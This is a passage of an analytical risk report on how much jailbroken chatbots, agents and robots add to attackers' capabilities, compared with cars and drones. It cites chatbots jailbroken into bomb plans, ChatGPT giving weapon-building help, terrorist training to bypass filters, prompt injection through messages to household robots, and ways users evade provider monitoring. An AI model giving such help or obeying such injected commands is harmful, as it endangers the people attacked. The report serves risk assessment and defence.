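The chatbot's contribution to the Palm Springs bombing is even less clear. On May 17, 2025, Guy Bartkus drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic, killing himself, injuring others and destroying the building. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes records from an AI chat application showing that Bartkus had researched how to make powerful explosions with a particular chemical. Prosecutors alleged that another man, Daniel Park, sent him about 180 pounds of that chemical, paid for 90 pounds more and stayed with him for two weeks, during which they ran experiments in a garage.

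No court had ruled on the complaint's allegations. If they are true, a human accomplice supplied the materials and may have helped with production, which a chatbot could not do. According to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025), investigators could not "conclusively" establish that the bomb contained the chemical Bartkus had asked about.

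The attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, was much deadlier. In February 2026, a former student shot dead eight people at home and at a school. *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes material from the attacker's chat history, including repeated conversations about building and using firearms and advice on a fault in a home-printed part. This is a journalist's finding, not an official one. The conversations show that ChatGPT gave practical help, but they alone can't show how many people would have died without it.

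OpenAI closed one of the attacker's accounts in June 2025 but found a second only after the shooting. Closing an account may therefore do little to slow someone who can open another.

GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, considers AI's specific impact hard to determine in the Las Vegas case and two others from 2025. In one, a 16-year-old used AI to prepare for a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland. In the other, a man arrested for throwing a home-made explosive onto New York subway tracks claimed he had used AI to help make it.

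Counts of such cases are growing. DW cites analysts who saw a notable rise during 2025 in attackers using AI to plan and prepare. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's tracker had more than 30 cases, according to WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026). *Southport Inquiry*, the news aggregator HeadTopics' account of a British public inquiry, links more than 30 cases to over 70 deaths. The account gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge attack, and its total appears to include everyone killed in these attacks, even people who would have died without any help from AI. Counts will also grow as more people use chatbots, because more attackers will have used one even if it made no difference to their attacks.

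Organised groups may gain more, because they already have people and supplies for the later steps. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They said the group uses chatbots to plan attacks and build more powerful explosives, and that ISIS has trained its commanders to get past safety filters. These are the former members' own accounts, and they don't show how much more harm the group did as a result.

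Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and had attack plans in under 12 hours. Two of the plans were for vehicle bombs, and a bomb squad commander confirmed that a bomb made from the recipe he saw would detonate. A jailbroken chatbot may therefore come close to solving the planning step for a conventional bomb. The test ended at that step, so it doesn't show how many people could have obtained the materials and built the bomb.

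### How much time safeguards cost an attacker

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives a way to calculate how much risk a chatbot adds when it has safeguards. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The calculation covers novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it.

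The model has two main parts. A *time-cost curve* gives the chance of success for each amount of time spent. A *willingness-to-pay distribution* shows how long different attackers will keep going before they give up. Together they give the yearly risk:

> **R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage per success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* is the distribution of how long attackers persist. The uplift is the risk with the protected chatbot minus the risk with no chatbot.

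In this calculation, safeguards delay the attacker. Suppose an attacker using an unprotected model would reach a certain chance of success after 30 days. If he must also spend 60 days finding ways around refusals and replacing banned accounts, he reaches the same chance after 90 days, by which time many people will have given up.

To estimate that delay, a developer pays skilled testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each answer takes. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around an account ban, and the developer adds that time to the total.

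In this invented example, 100 people make an attempt each year, and every month of useful work with the protected model requires two more months of getting around safeguards.

| Gives up after | People | Chance of success, no AI | Unprotected AI | Protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 0.5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.08** | **0.41** | **0.09** |

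The unprotected model adds 0.33 expected successes a year, and the protected one adds 0.01. The safeguards don't make success impossible, but they delay it, and most people in the example give up early. The same delay would achieve much less against a group as persistent as Aum.

The formula treats attempts as independent, but a *universal jailbreak*, which works on any question, would help every attacker at once. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if one suddenly appeared. Risk rose quickly and then levelled off, but it took three months to pass the developer's limit. The developer in their example had promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month.

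Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, so it leaves out people who try because a chatbot encouraged them. They warn that the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, or when the harm comes too quickly for the developer to respond.

Both conditions apply to a robot jailbreak. The attacker may need only one successful command, so he doesn't have to get around the safeguards hundreds of times. A developer who fixes the flaw within a month may stop the next attack, but stopping the first one requires a safeguard that works before the robot moves.

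### Agents that act without a body

A *software agent* is an AI system that does tasks on a computer, such as running programs or sending messages, without a person performing each step. It falls between a chatbot and a robot because it acts on its own output, like a robot, but is easy to copy, like a chatbot.

An attacker who wants hundreds of AI agents to break into a company's computers needs only the computing power to run them. To use robots, he would have to buy each one and get it into place. Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's technology audits, told Cybernews that people already use AI to attack computer systems, and that agents do the work themselves.

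An agent can therefore break into a computer in a few steps, but causing an injury usually takes more. Stealing data doesn't physically hurt anyone. An agent would have to disrupt something that people's safety depends on, such as a hospital's computers, and the staff might still be able to treat patients without them. Copying can increase the maximum financial damage long before it increases the maximum number of deaths.

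AI agents could also take over some of the attacker's steps. Walsh pointed out that a chatbot can't go to the store for an attacker. He drew a comparison with travel, where a chatbot can plan a holiday and an agent might one day book it. An agent that ordered materials would save the attacker some work, but the attacker would still have to receive them and build the weapon.

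## What does a jailbroken robot add to cars and consumer drones?

A jailbroken robot adds little for an attacker who can drive a car at people, or who has a drone and an explosive for it to carry. It adds more where a car or a drone can't easily go, such as inside a home or a hospital. A driverless car could add the most, because it is as heavy as an ordinary car and needs no driver. In many of these cases, though, the attacker could steer the machine by remote control without a jailbreak.

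The reasoning is a *substitution argument*. An attacker chooses the best means available, so a new one adds harm only to the extent that it can do more harm than what he would otherwise have used. If a man could kill two people with a car or one with a robot, giving him the robot adds no harm. But if he can't get near his victim and a robot is already in the room, any harm he does with the robot is added harm.

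Real attackers don't always choose the most harmful method. Some copy what they have seen on the news, so a widely reported robot attack might attract imitators who would otherwise have used a car and killed more people. The argument also assumes a fixed number of attackers, but robots may appeal to people who would never drive into a crowd.

### What attackers do with vehicles

Jenkins and Butterworth (2025), in *Update on Vehicle Rammings*, counted 270 deliberate attacks on the public worldwide from 2013 to mid-2025. The attacks killed 480 people and injured 2,757, an average of 1.8 deaths and 10.2 injuries per attack. The count leaves out road rage and attacks on people the driver knew.

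A few attacks caused a large share of the deaths. In July 2016, a man drove a large truck at about 55 mph through a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people and wounding at least 450. On January 1, 2025, a man who claimed allegiance to ISIS drove a rented truck into people celebrating the New Year in New Orleans, killing 14 and injuring 57. In November 2024, a man upset about his divorce settlement drove into people exercising at a stadium in Zhuhai, China. In an earlier article, *Is It Time to Think Seriously About Vehicle Ramming Attacks?* (2025), Jenkins and Butterworth attribute half of 71 recent deaths to one attack in China, evidently this one, which would mean it killed about 35 people.

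These three attacks account for more than a quarter of the 480 deaths, and the other 267 killed about 1.3 people each on average. The United States had 85 attacks and 56 deaths, but 22 of those deaths came from the New Orleans attack and a 2017 attack in New York. The remaining 83 attacks caused 34 deaths, so at least 49 of the 85, more than half, killed nobody.

The deadliest vehicle rammings involved large vehicles moving fast through crowds that could not get away. In developed countries, rammings on pedestrianised streets killed 4.6 people on average, compared with 0.8 on ordinary streets. A small robot lacks both the size and the speed that made these attacks deadly.

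Jenkins and Butterworth call a vehicle the weapon most available to most people in developed countries, and they ask why there aren't more rammings. Their data include only about 21 a year worldwide, although hundreds of millions of people can drive. A shortage of weapons can't explain why rammings are so rare, so putting another weapon on sale may not raise the number of attacks much.

Part of their answer is the danger to the driver, since about 27 per cent of the attackers in their full database died. They contrast this with 1968 and 1969, when there were 112 airline hijackings and no hijacker died. Hijackings were far more common then than rammings are now. If fear of dying deters people, a weapon that can be used from a distance could lead to more attacks, even if each one did less harm than a car attack.

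### What attackers do with drones

An attacker can already use a drone to strike from a distance. Islamic State used consumer drones to drop grenades and mortar shells, according to *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026). Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. In the Sahel, the jihadist group JNIM has used drones in more than 100 violent incidents in three years, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026).

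The best recent counts of drone attacks come from Latin America. *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), a report by the United Nations Mine Action Service, dates the first documented armed drones in Colombia to 2019. Colombia's defence ministry recorded 61 effective drone attacks on government forces in 2024 and 333 in 2025. The Guardian reported that ACLED, a research group that tracks political violence, counted fewer attacks but found a similar rise, from 38 in 2024 to 149 in 2025. Al Jazeera's *'Hear them before I see them'* gives the ministry's total for deaths and injuries in 2025.

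Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, recorded 221 armed drone incidents by cartels and other criminal groups in Mexico over five years. Only 27 of these killed anyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026).

| | Attacks | Killed | Injured | Killed per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
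| Vehicle rammings, worldwide, 2013 to mid-2025 | 270 | 480 | 2,757 | 1.8 |
| Armed drones, Mexico, 2021–2025 | 221 | 77 | Not reported | 0.35 |
| Armed drones, Colombia, 2025 | 333 | 20 | 297 | 0.06 |

UNMAS gives a much higher figure for Colombia, attributing 938 military casualties in 2025 and 464 in 2023 to armed drones. But the ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023, so UNMAS's figures probably include casualties from other causes.

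The last column understates how dangerous drones are. Many of the drone attacks in Colombia targeted soldiers and police, who can take cover or shoot back, while most of the rammings targeted unprepared civilians. An attacker can also fly a drone again, whereas a ramming usually ends with the driver dead or under arrest. In March 2024, one Mexican group carried out 15 drone attacks in 72 hours.

These groups also have advantages that a lone attacker in a peaceful city does not. Colombian armed groups recruited explosives experts from among former guerrillas and can hire technicians to modify drones. Outside war zones, armed drones have a poor record. Paterson and Khalil describe failed attempts to kill Venezuela's president in 2018 and Iraq's prime minister in 2021. They also list plots that police stopped, including two in 2024, one against a Pride parade in Phoenix and one against a power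 station in Nashville. The explosive is usually the difficult part, and a robot would also need one to do the same damage.

Military attacks show what drones can do with a state's support, but they don't belong in the baseline for a private attacker. A state can buy drones in bulk, train pilots and supply military explosives. In April 2026, three Russian strikes on public spaces in Ukraine's Nikopol district killed 10 civilians and injured more than 50 within three days, according to ACLED's *Witold Stupnicki on increased Russian “human safaris” in Ukraine* (2026). Paterson and Khalil think domestic extremists won't match battlefield drones, though the war has shown how far people can modify commercial ones.

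Drone users also use the word "jailbreaking" for disabling the software that blocks a drone from entering restricted airspace. This doesn't require bypassing an AI model's refusals. DJI, which makes about 70 per cent of the world's consumer drones, announced in November 2025 that it would replace these blocks with warnings, so its customers will have fewer restrictions to disable.

### Price, speed and payload

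The table below assumes a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h. The drone is DJI's Mavic 4 Pro, which DJI lists with a top speed of 25 metres per second. The robot dog is Unitree's Go2, with figures from its product page, *New Creature of Embodied AI*. The humanoid is Unitree's G1, which the company sells from $13,500. The Mavic and similar camera drones are not built to carry cargo, so the table uses the payload and range that UNMAS gives for adapted commercial drones in Colombia.

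| | Car | Consumer drone | Robot dog | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Nothing extra if the attacker owns or borrows one | About $1,000 to $2,200 for similar models | $1,600 to $4,500, before tax and freight | From $13,500 |
| Mass | 1,500 kg | About 1 kg | About 15 kg | About 35 kg |
| Speed | 14 m/s | 25 m/s | 2.5 m/s for the cheapest version | 2 m/s |
| Payload | Several hundred kg | Up to 5 kg | 7 to 8 kg | About 2 kg per arm |
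| Range | Hundreds of km | 4 to 8 km | Up to 18 km on one battery, in theory | Up to 14 km on one battery, in theory |
| Skill | Driving | Easy to fly, harder to arm | A phone app | An app to make it walk, programming for most other tasks |

The car is better than either robot on every measure except access to small spaces. The drone is faster than both, can fly over walls, and costs much less than the humanoid. The Go2 can carry somewhat more than a drone and run for one to two hours, compared with 22 to 60 minutes for the Colombian drones. But it can't open a door, and the cheapest version can only climb steps up to about 15 cm high, which is lower than many stairs.

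The cheapest Go2 is also slow enough for most adults to outrun, at 2.5 metres per second. The 5 metres per second that Unitree advertises is a laboratory maximum for versions that cost $4,500 or more.

A more expensive robot can carry more. Boston Dynamics' Spot costs around $75,000, according to Robey in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*. The maker's *Spot Specifications* list a recommended maximum load of about 20 kg, four times what the Colombian drones carry. But an attacker could buy a van that carries far more for less than $75,000.

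A humanoid's main advantage over cars and drones should be its hands, which could in principle open doors and use tools made for people. The basic G1 comes without fingered hands, which are an optional extra on the more expensive version, and Unitree rates each arm for only about 2 kg. The comparison could change quickly as stronger humanoids go on sale.

### Why impact energy is a poor guide to injury

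A moving object's *kinetic energy* is half its mass times the square of its speed:

> **E = ½ × m × v²**

The car has about 145,000 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 2,000 times the humanoid's 70 joules and 3,000 times the cheapest robot dog's 47.

These ratios exaggerate the difference for a single victim, because a car keeps most of its energy after hitting someone. Suppose a machine of mass *m* hits a standing person of mass *M*, and the two then move together at the same speed. The energy that goes into deforming the machine and the person is:

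> **E<sub>lost</sub> = ½ × (m × M) / (m + M) × v²**

| | Total energy | Energy lost in hitting a 70 kg person |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 50 km/h | 145,000 J | 6,500 J |
| Robot dog at 2.5 m/s | 47 J | 39 J |
| Robot dog at 5 m/s | 188 J | 154 J |
| Humanoid at 2 m/s | 70 J | 47 J |

The car's advantage over the humanoid falls from about 2,000 times to about 140, which is still very large. The car also throws the person forward at almost its own speed, so there is a second impact when they hit the ground. A robot that walks into someone nearly stops, but the car keeps about 91 per cent of its energy after the collision and can go on to hit the next person, which is much of the reason rammings are so deadly in crowds.

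Even the energy lost in the collision doesn't predict injury well. A knife can kill with very little energy because its force acts on a tiny area. The same push may leave a shoulder unhurt but seriously damage an eye. A drone at top speed has about 330 joules of kinetic energy, nearly five times as much as the humanoid, but people fear drones mainly because of what they can drop.

A fall can also do more damage than the robot's own impact. When a 70 kg person falls and their centre of mass drops by 80 cm, about 550 joules are released, nearly eight times the energy of the walking humanoid. A robot dog could therefore kill a frail person by gently nudging them off balance at the top of a staircase.

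Kinetic energy also leaves out crushing, because a motor can keep pushing after the robot has stopped moving. The G1's knee can produce 90 newton-metres of torque, which at 30 cm from the joint is a force of 300 newtons, about the weight of a 30 kg object. That could hurt someone whose hand was trapped in the joint, even though the robot had almost no kinetic energy. For these reasons, the energy figures are good evidence that a small robot can't do as much harm as a car driven into a crowd, but weak evidence that it is safe beside a hospital bed.

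### A robot already inside the building

The four settings where a robot could add the most harm are inferred from what the machines can do, and the attack data above include none of them.

A robot that works in a home, hospital or secured building is already past the locks and guards that would stop a car. It may spend hours near people who can't move away quickly, such as patients in bed, and the staff are used to seeing it. Robey reports that the New York police, SpaceX and the oil company Chevron all use Spot.

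An attacker's best alternative to a jailbroken robot depends on where he is. A visitor already in a hospital ward could hurt a patient with his hands, so the robot adds little for him, except perhaps the chance to make the injury look like an accident. An attacker outside the building might be able to do almost no harm there without the robot. The robot could also cause harm without using force, for example by taking medicine to the wrong patient, unless a nurse checked it first.

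A jailbreak matters most here if the attacker can talk to the robot but can't log in to it. A hospital might let anyone ask a delivery robot for directions but allow only staff to control its movements. If the same language model handles both, a visitor might use a jailbreak to make the robot perform an action reserved for staff. An attacker with a staff password could give the order without a jailbreak. The hospital could block the jailbreak by having separate software check who is allowed to order each action, regardless of the model's output.

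The robot could also help an attacker by gathering information. The jailbroken Jackal found people and unstable furniture in a room and reported where they were. In a secured building, that information could be more useful to an attacker than anything the robot could do physically, although a hacked security camera might provide much of it.

At worst, an attack with one jailbroken robot could do far less harm than a vehicle ramming, because the robot can reach only the people in one ward or household before somebody switches it off.

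### Turning a victim's own robot against them

An attacker who uses the victim's own robot doesn't have to buy one or carry it anywhere. He could be in another country, far beyond the 4 to 8 km range of the Colombian drones. He has few other options at that distance. He could send threats, mail something dangerous or pay someone nearby to carry out the attack, but he would depend on a delivery for the second and an accomplice for the third.

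The most likely attacker may be someone the victim knows. A former partner who still has the password to a household robot could use it to watch, frighten or injure the person who lives there. Because this attacker wants to hurt one particular person, stalking and attacks in the home are better baselines than rammings and terrorist attacks. With the robot, the former partner would not have to turn up in person.

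An attacker would usually not need a jailbreak. Unitree's Go2 has a phone app and a built-in mobile connection, and the company advertises remote control and live video as features. Anyone who gets into the owner's account could probably drive the robot directly, without going through a language model that might refuse.

A jailbreak is useful to an attacker who has no password but can get text to the model. If a household robot reads its owner's messages to help with errands, a stranger could send one with hidden instructions. The attack would work only if the model treated the message as an order and did not refuse to do something dangerous. Both failures are plausible, but a manufacturer could block the attack by preventing message text from ever triggering movement.

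### An attacker who wants to stay away

An attacker who wants to avoid being present can use a drone, and outdoors a robot is rarely a better choice. UNMAS lists lower risk to the operator as one reason Colombian groups use drones. A drone also leaves much faster than a robot dog, which someone could pick up or tip over.

A ground robot could be the better choice indoors, where drones are noisy and hard to fly, or for carrying a heavier load. The load could make the robot much more dangerous than its own weight suggests. Robey describes a version of the Go2 with a flamethrower that is sold for less than $10,000. The danger comes from the flamethrower, which the owner can use through the Go2's ordinary app without a jailbreak.

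The Go2's app already lets its owner map an area and set a path for the robot to follow by itself, so an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak just to avoid steering the robot or staying connected to it. A language model would help only if the task required judgement along the way, such as finding a particular person. The model's refusal could then stop the attack, and a jailbreak would let the robot do something it couldn't do through the app.

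### A car with no driver

Vehicle ramming is the deadliest ordinary means of attack, and its clearest disadvantage is that drivers have faced a 27 per cent chance of death. A driverless car has the same weight but removes that risk. The other robots remove it too, but none is nearly as destructive in a crowd.

Whether a jailbreak could turn such a car into a weapon depends on what its language model controls. If the model talks to passengers and can only set a destination, a jailbreak only lets the attacker choose where the car goes. If it plans the car's movements, a jailbreak could produce a dangerous manoeuvre, though separate braking software might still stop the car. The jailbroken Dolphins model wrote plans to hit pedestrians, but it was tested on recorded video and did not control a car. An attacker who broke into the steering and braking systems would not need to jailbreak the model,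 and could also try to turn off the collision-prevention software.

Driverless cars would add deaths mainly by increasing the number of attacks. Rammings killed about 38 people a year in Jenkins and Butterworth's data. If remote control led to a tenth more attacks of the same severity, it would add about four deaths a year. If it only let the same attackers stay at home, it would add none. It might even save lives in that case, if the cars' safety systems stopped some of the attacks. One attack as deadly as the one in Nice every ten years would add more than eight deaths a year, so the estimate depends heavily on whether an attacker could get a large driverless truck into a crowd at full speed.

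## Is a robot attack easier to trace and deter than covert information seeking?

A robot attack usually leaves more evidence than a question typed into a chatbot, but this should lower the estimated number of robot attacks only slightly. Most of the evidence becomes useful after someone has been hurt, it can implicate the wrong person, and some attackers don't care whether they get caught. Someone who uses a chatbot's advice to make a weapon also leaves evidence once he starts buying materials.

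Expected harm depends partly on how many attacks are attempted and how likely each is to succeed. *Detection* means noticing a planned attack in time to stop it, which lowers the chance of success. *Deterrence* means that someone decides not to attack because he fears the consequences, so there are fewer attempts. *Attribution* means working out who was responsible after an attack. It comes too late to prevent that attack, but it can prevent later ones by getting the attacker imprisoned or deterring others.

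### Why the chance of capture matters more than the sentence

Lengthening already long prison sentences deters little crime, according to the studies Nagin finds most convincing in *Deterrence*. In Florida, offenders face much harsher punishment from the age of 18, but researchers who followed individual criminal records found no clear drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law had more effect, as people who risked 25 years or more for their next serious offence had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people who did not.

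Putting more police on the streets has a more consistent effect. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols in high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply, while crimes such as fraud, which depend less on visible policing, changed less.

One explanation is that someone who is arrested can lose his job and his friends, whatever the sentence. A review by Tyler (2024) also ranks the likelihood of punishment first, then its speed, then its severity.

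Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being visible before it happens. He found little evidence that catching more offenders afterwards deters others, and he doubts that better investigations raise the risk of capture much. A robot's records may therefore deter attackers less than a guard at the door, because investigators read them only after the attack. The guard may also deter less than usual, because an attacker who controls the robot remotely doesn't have to get past him.

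Most of this research concerns ordinary crime and may not apply well to terrorism. Nagin notes that the certainty of punishment deters only if the punishment brings a "distasteful consequence". Someone who expects to die during an attack doesn't expect a trial or prison, so a higher chance of capture or a longer sentence gives him little reason to stop. Livelsberger and Bartkus both died in their attacks, and DW reports that the Tumbler Ridge attacker killed herself. Such people might still give up if they expected to fail.

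Robots may appeal most to attackers who want to survive, since anyone willing to die could drive a car into a crowd himself. If so, fear of capture should deter robot attackers more than it deters drivers who carry out vehicle rammings.

### What a robot leaves behind

No police force appears to have published an investigation of an attack with a jailbroken robot, so the table below is based on how the machines work. *Telemetry* is data about a machine's condition and movements that it automatically sends to a remote server.

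| Evidence | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase record | Who bought the robot | Whether the buyer still had it or gave the order |
| Serial number | Which sale the robot came from | Who controlled it that day |
| Video | What the robot did and who was nearby | Who gave an order from elsewhere |
| Command log | The order's wording, time and account | Who was using the account |
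| Telemetry | Where the robot was and how it moved | Whether an order or a fault caused the movement |
| Drone identification signal | Which drone it was and where its operator stood | The operator's name, if he never registered the drone |

The command log could be the best evidence of a jailbreak. If it shows that the robot refused an order to hit someone and then obeyed a reworded version, the attacker will struggle to claim that the injury was an accident. Someone who steers the robot with an ordinary remote control leaves no such record of intent.

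Some robots also send a lot of telemetry. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* describes tests of Unitree's G1 by the security company Alias Robotics. The humanoid sent reports to two servers every five minutes and kept a connection open to a third. It transmitted joint force, motion, sound, video and location data without notice to its owner.

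This is a serious privacy problem, but the same data could help investigators. Force readings from the robot's joints, for example, might show whether an arm pushed someone or only brushed against them. Police outside China would probably need help from a Chinese company or the Chinese government to get the data. Telemetry also can't deter potential attackers who don't know it exists.

To make drones traceable, American rules require most of them to broadcast an identification number, their position, and the position of the operator or the take-off point. The signal is useful only if someone nearby receives it, and a home-built drone may not send one. Ground robots don't appear to have an equivalent rule.

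### When the evidence leads to the owner

Most of this evidence identifies a machine. If an attacker abroad hijacks a robot, its serial number and purchase record lead to the owner, who may know nothing about the attack.

Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as the product of several probabilities, such as the chances of arrest and of conviction after arrest. Multiplying invented probabilities in the same way illustrates how much a hijacking changes the risk of capture.

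| Stage | Attacker uses his own robot | Attacker abroad hijacks one |
|---|---|---|
| Police identify the robot | 95% | 95% |
| They work out who gave the order | 90% | 20% |
| They arrest him | 90% | 20% |
| **All three** | **77%** | **4%** |

Better serial numbers would barely affect the hijacker, whose overall risk would stay at about 4 per cent even if police could identify every robot. To raise it much, police would need to trace the connection he used and get another country to arrest him.

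Some hijackers would have to come close to the robot at least once. In Alias Robotics' tests, anyone within Bluetooth range could take over a G1 and then keep control by adding a remote account. A security camera might have recorded the visit, but if the attack came months later, its owner might have deleted the video.

A known security flaw also lets a guilty owner claim that somebody else was in control. Manufacturers could help both innocent owners and the police by keeping a copy of the command log where a hijacker can't change it.

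### A monitored account and a model at home

A company that runs a chatbot can read what its users ask. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says automated systems flag suspicious accounts for trained staff, who consider the surrounding conversation and can ban the user. The company investigates the most serious cases further and tells the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others. OpenAI promises less for biological misuse. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions suspending accounts and says the company may notify the police "in egregious cases".

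Human review is necessary because attackers are rare. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 500 of them are planning an attack. A system that flags 99 per cent of the attackers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 495 attackers and about 500,000 innocent people. About one flagged user in a thousand would be planning an attack.

The companies have published little about how well their reviews work. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but gave no baseline for judging that number. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose data when it believes this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, criticizes the company for not publishing its threshold for disclosure or saying who decides.

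American companies also have no federal duty to report users who ask how to kill people, according to Mediafax's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting (*WSJ*). One ChatGPT user got detailed instructions for making the poison ricin and mentioned killing their parents. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the authorities.

Nobody reviews conversations with an open-weight model running on a home computer. The questions and answers may remain on the computer, but police need a reason to search it. An attacker who fears a chatbot company's monitoring can therefore switch to an open-weight model, though it may be less capable. Monitoring probably deters careful attackers from using the best models more than it deters them from seeking information.

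### Warnings that companies caught and missed

The worst known failure came before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, when OpenAI banned the attacker's account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to a Canadian minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and a human reviewer had examined it. The company did not contact the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account under its newer rules, which no longer depend on a user stating the target, means and timing of an attack.

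OpenAI also had a system for spotting banned users who returned, but it missed the attacker's second account. Better referral rules don't help if the company does not recognise a returning user.

Companies have since alerted the police in several cases. The table's main source is the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.

| Place and date | Warning sign | Who raised the alarm | Result |
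|---|---|---|---|
| Palm Beach County, spring 2026 | Threats to kill a former girlfriend | OpenAI told the FBI | Guilty plea and eight years' probation |
| San Antonio, August 2026 | Questions about shooting at a nearby school | The FBI told local police | Arrest on a felony charge |
| San Francisco, August 2026 | Threat against Anthropic's chief executive | Anthropic told police | No arrest or charge |
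| Lee County, Florida, September 2026 | Threat to shoot up the sheriff's office | Anthropic told police | Arrest on a felony charge |

In another case, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI contacted the FBI. Uçar (2026), in *ChatGPT'ye öyle şeyler yazdı ki, FBI devreye girdi!*, reports that the farmer had spent two months telling ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and carry out an attack.

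These cases show that monitoring can catch people who openly describe violence. It is unclear how many attacks this prevented, since the man in San Francisco said he had been joking and the woman in Lee County said she used Claude as a diary. The cases also reveal little about people who hide their intentions. Someone who asks only technical questions about a pathogen gives a reviewer much less evidence of intent than someone who threatens a sheriff.

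A report to the police can also take days. Brinsa reports that the San Francisco user made his threat on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday morning. That could be soon enough to stop someone who needs months to make a weapon, but someone with a jailbroken robot could have carried out the attack that Friday.

In other cases, police recovered the conversations only after the attack. They could use Livelsberger's conversations to help explain what he did, but not to stop or punish him. In the Palm Springs case, prosecutors cited Bartkus's chat records when they charged an alleged accomplice, who died in custody before any trial.

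### Hidden questions and visible weapons

Text misuse is covert mainly while a person is asking for information. To use the answer, he must obtain materials, make the weapon and release it, and he can break the law or attract attention long before he hurts anyone. *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October 2026 that a federal grand jury had indicted a man for possessing the toxin. Possession can be a crime by itself, so prosecutors don't have to wait for an attack.

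Fear of leaving evidence can also deter even someone willing to kill from taking a necessary step. It kept Aum Shinrikyo from ordering a dangerous bacterial strain. But investigators can miss evidence, as the Japanese police did when they did not test samples from the cult's anthrax spraying.

Robot misuse isn't always obvious. If a hospital robot brings a patient the wrong medicine or knocks over someone frail, the staff may assume it malfunctioned and not think to check the command log for evidence of an attacker.

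### Seven years to name a suspect

Releasing a weapon leaves evidence, but that evidence may not quickly reveal who was responsible. In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to three media offices and two American senators. Twenty-two people became ill and five died, according to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011). The FBI took seven years to conclude that Bruce Ivins, a government microbiologist, had sent the letters. He killed himself in July 2008 while the FBI was preparing charges, so the case against him never went to trial.

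The FBI asked the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, to review the science behind the investigation. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the FBI correctly identified the main organism as the Ames strain of anthrax, but that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the spores came from.

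The committee also disputed the FBI's claim that only Ivins had the specialised knowledge to prepare the spores, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted For Overstating Science In Anthrax Case* (2011). The committee did not judge whether he was guilty. The Justice Department and the FBI replied that it had not reviewed the evidence from traditional detective work, and that the investigation as a whole had decided the case.

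The 2001 letters helped investigators because they were obviously part of an attack, carried postmarks, and contained a strain that few people could get. A contagious pathogen released without a message might look like a natural outbreak at first, and the disease could spread far from where it began before anyone suspected an attack. An attacker who knew this would have less reason to fear capture.

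Chatbots could make attribution harder, because if more people can learn how to prepare a pathogen, investigators can exclude fewer suspects for lack of knowledge. But a suspect's saved chatbot conversations could provide a kind of evidence of planning that investigators did not have in 2001.

### How much to change the number of attempts

Suppose 100 people a year would attack someone with their own robots if nobody could trace them. If 30 don't care about being caught, and the risk of capture deters a fifth of the other 70, the number of attacks falls to 86. If it deters half of the 70, the number falls to 65. The smaller reduction seems more plausible, since doubling police patrols reduced crime calls by only 6 to 13 per cent. There is no reason to assume any reduction for attackers abroad who hijack robots and expect to escape.

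Some people deterred from using a robot might attack with a car or a knife instead. A driver who rams a crowd is at the scene, where the police can shoot or arrest him, while someone who uses a robot can be far away. Even a traceable robot may therefore offer a better chance of escape than a car, so robots could increase the number of attempted attacks.

Attackers left evidence when they bought materials and released weapons before chatbots existed, so that evidence is already part of the baseline for text jailbreaks. Monitoring conversations adds a new risk of capture, but only for people who use a monitored service. It could considerably reduce attempts by careless users but have almost no effect on someone who uses an open-weight model at home.

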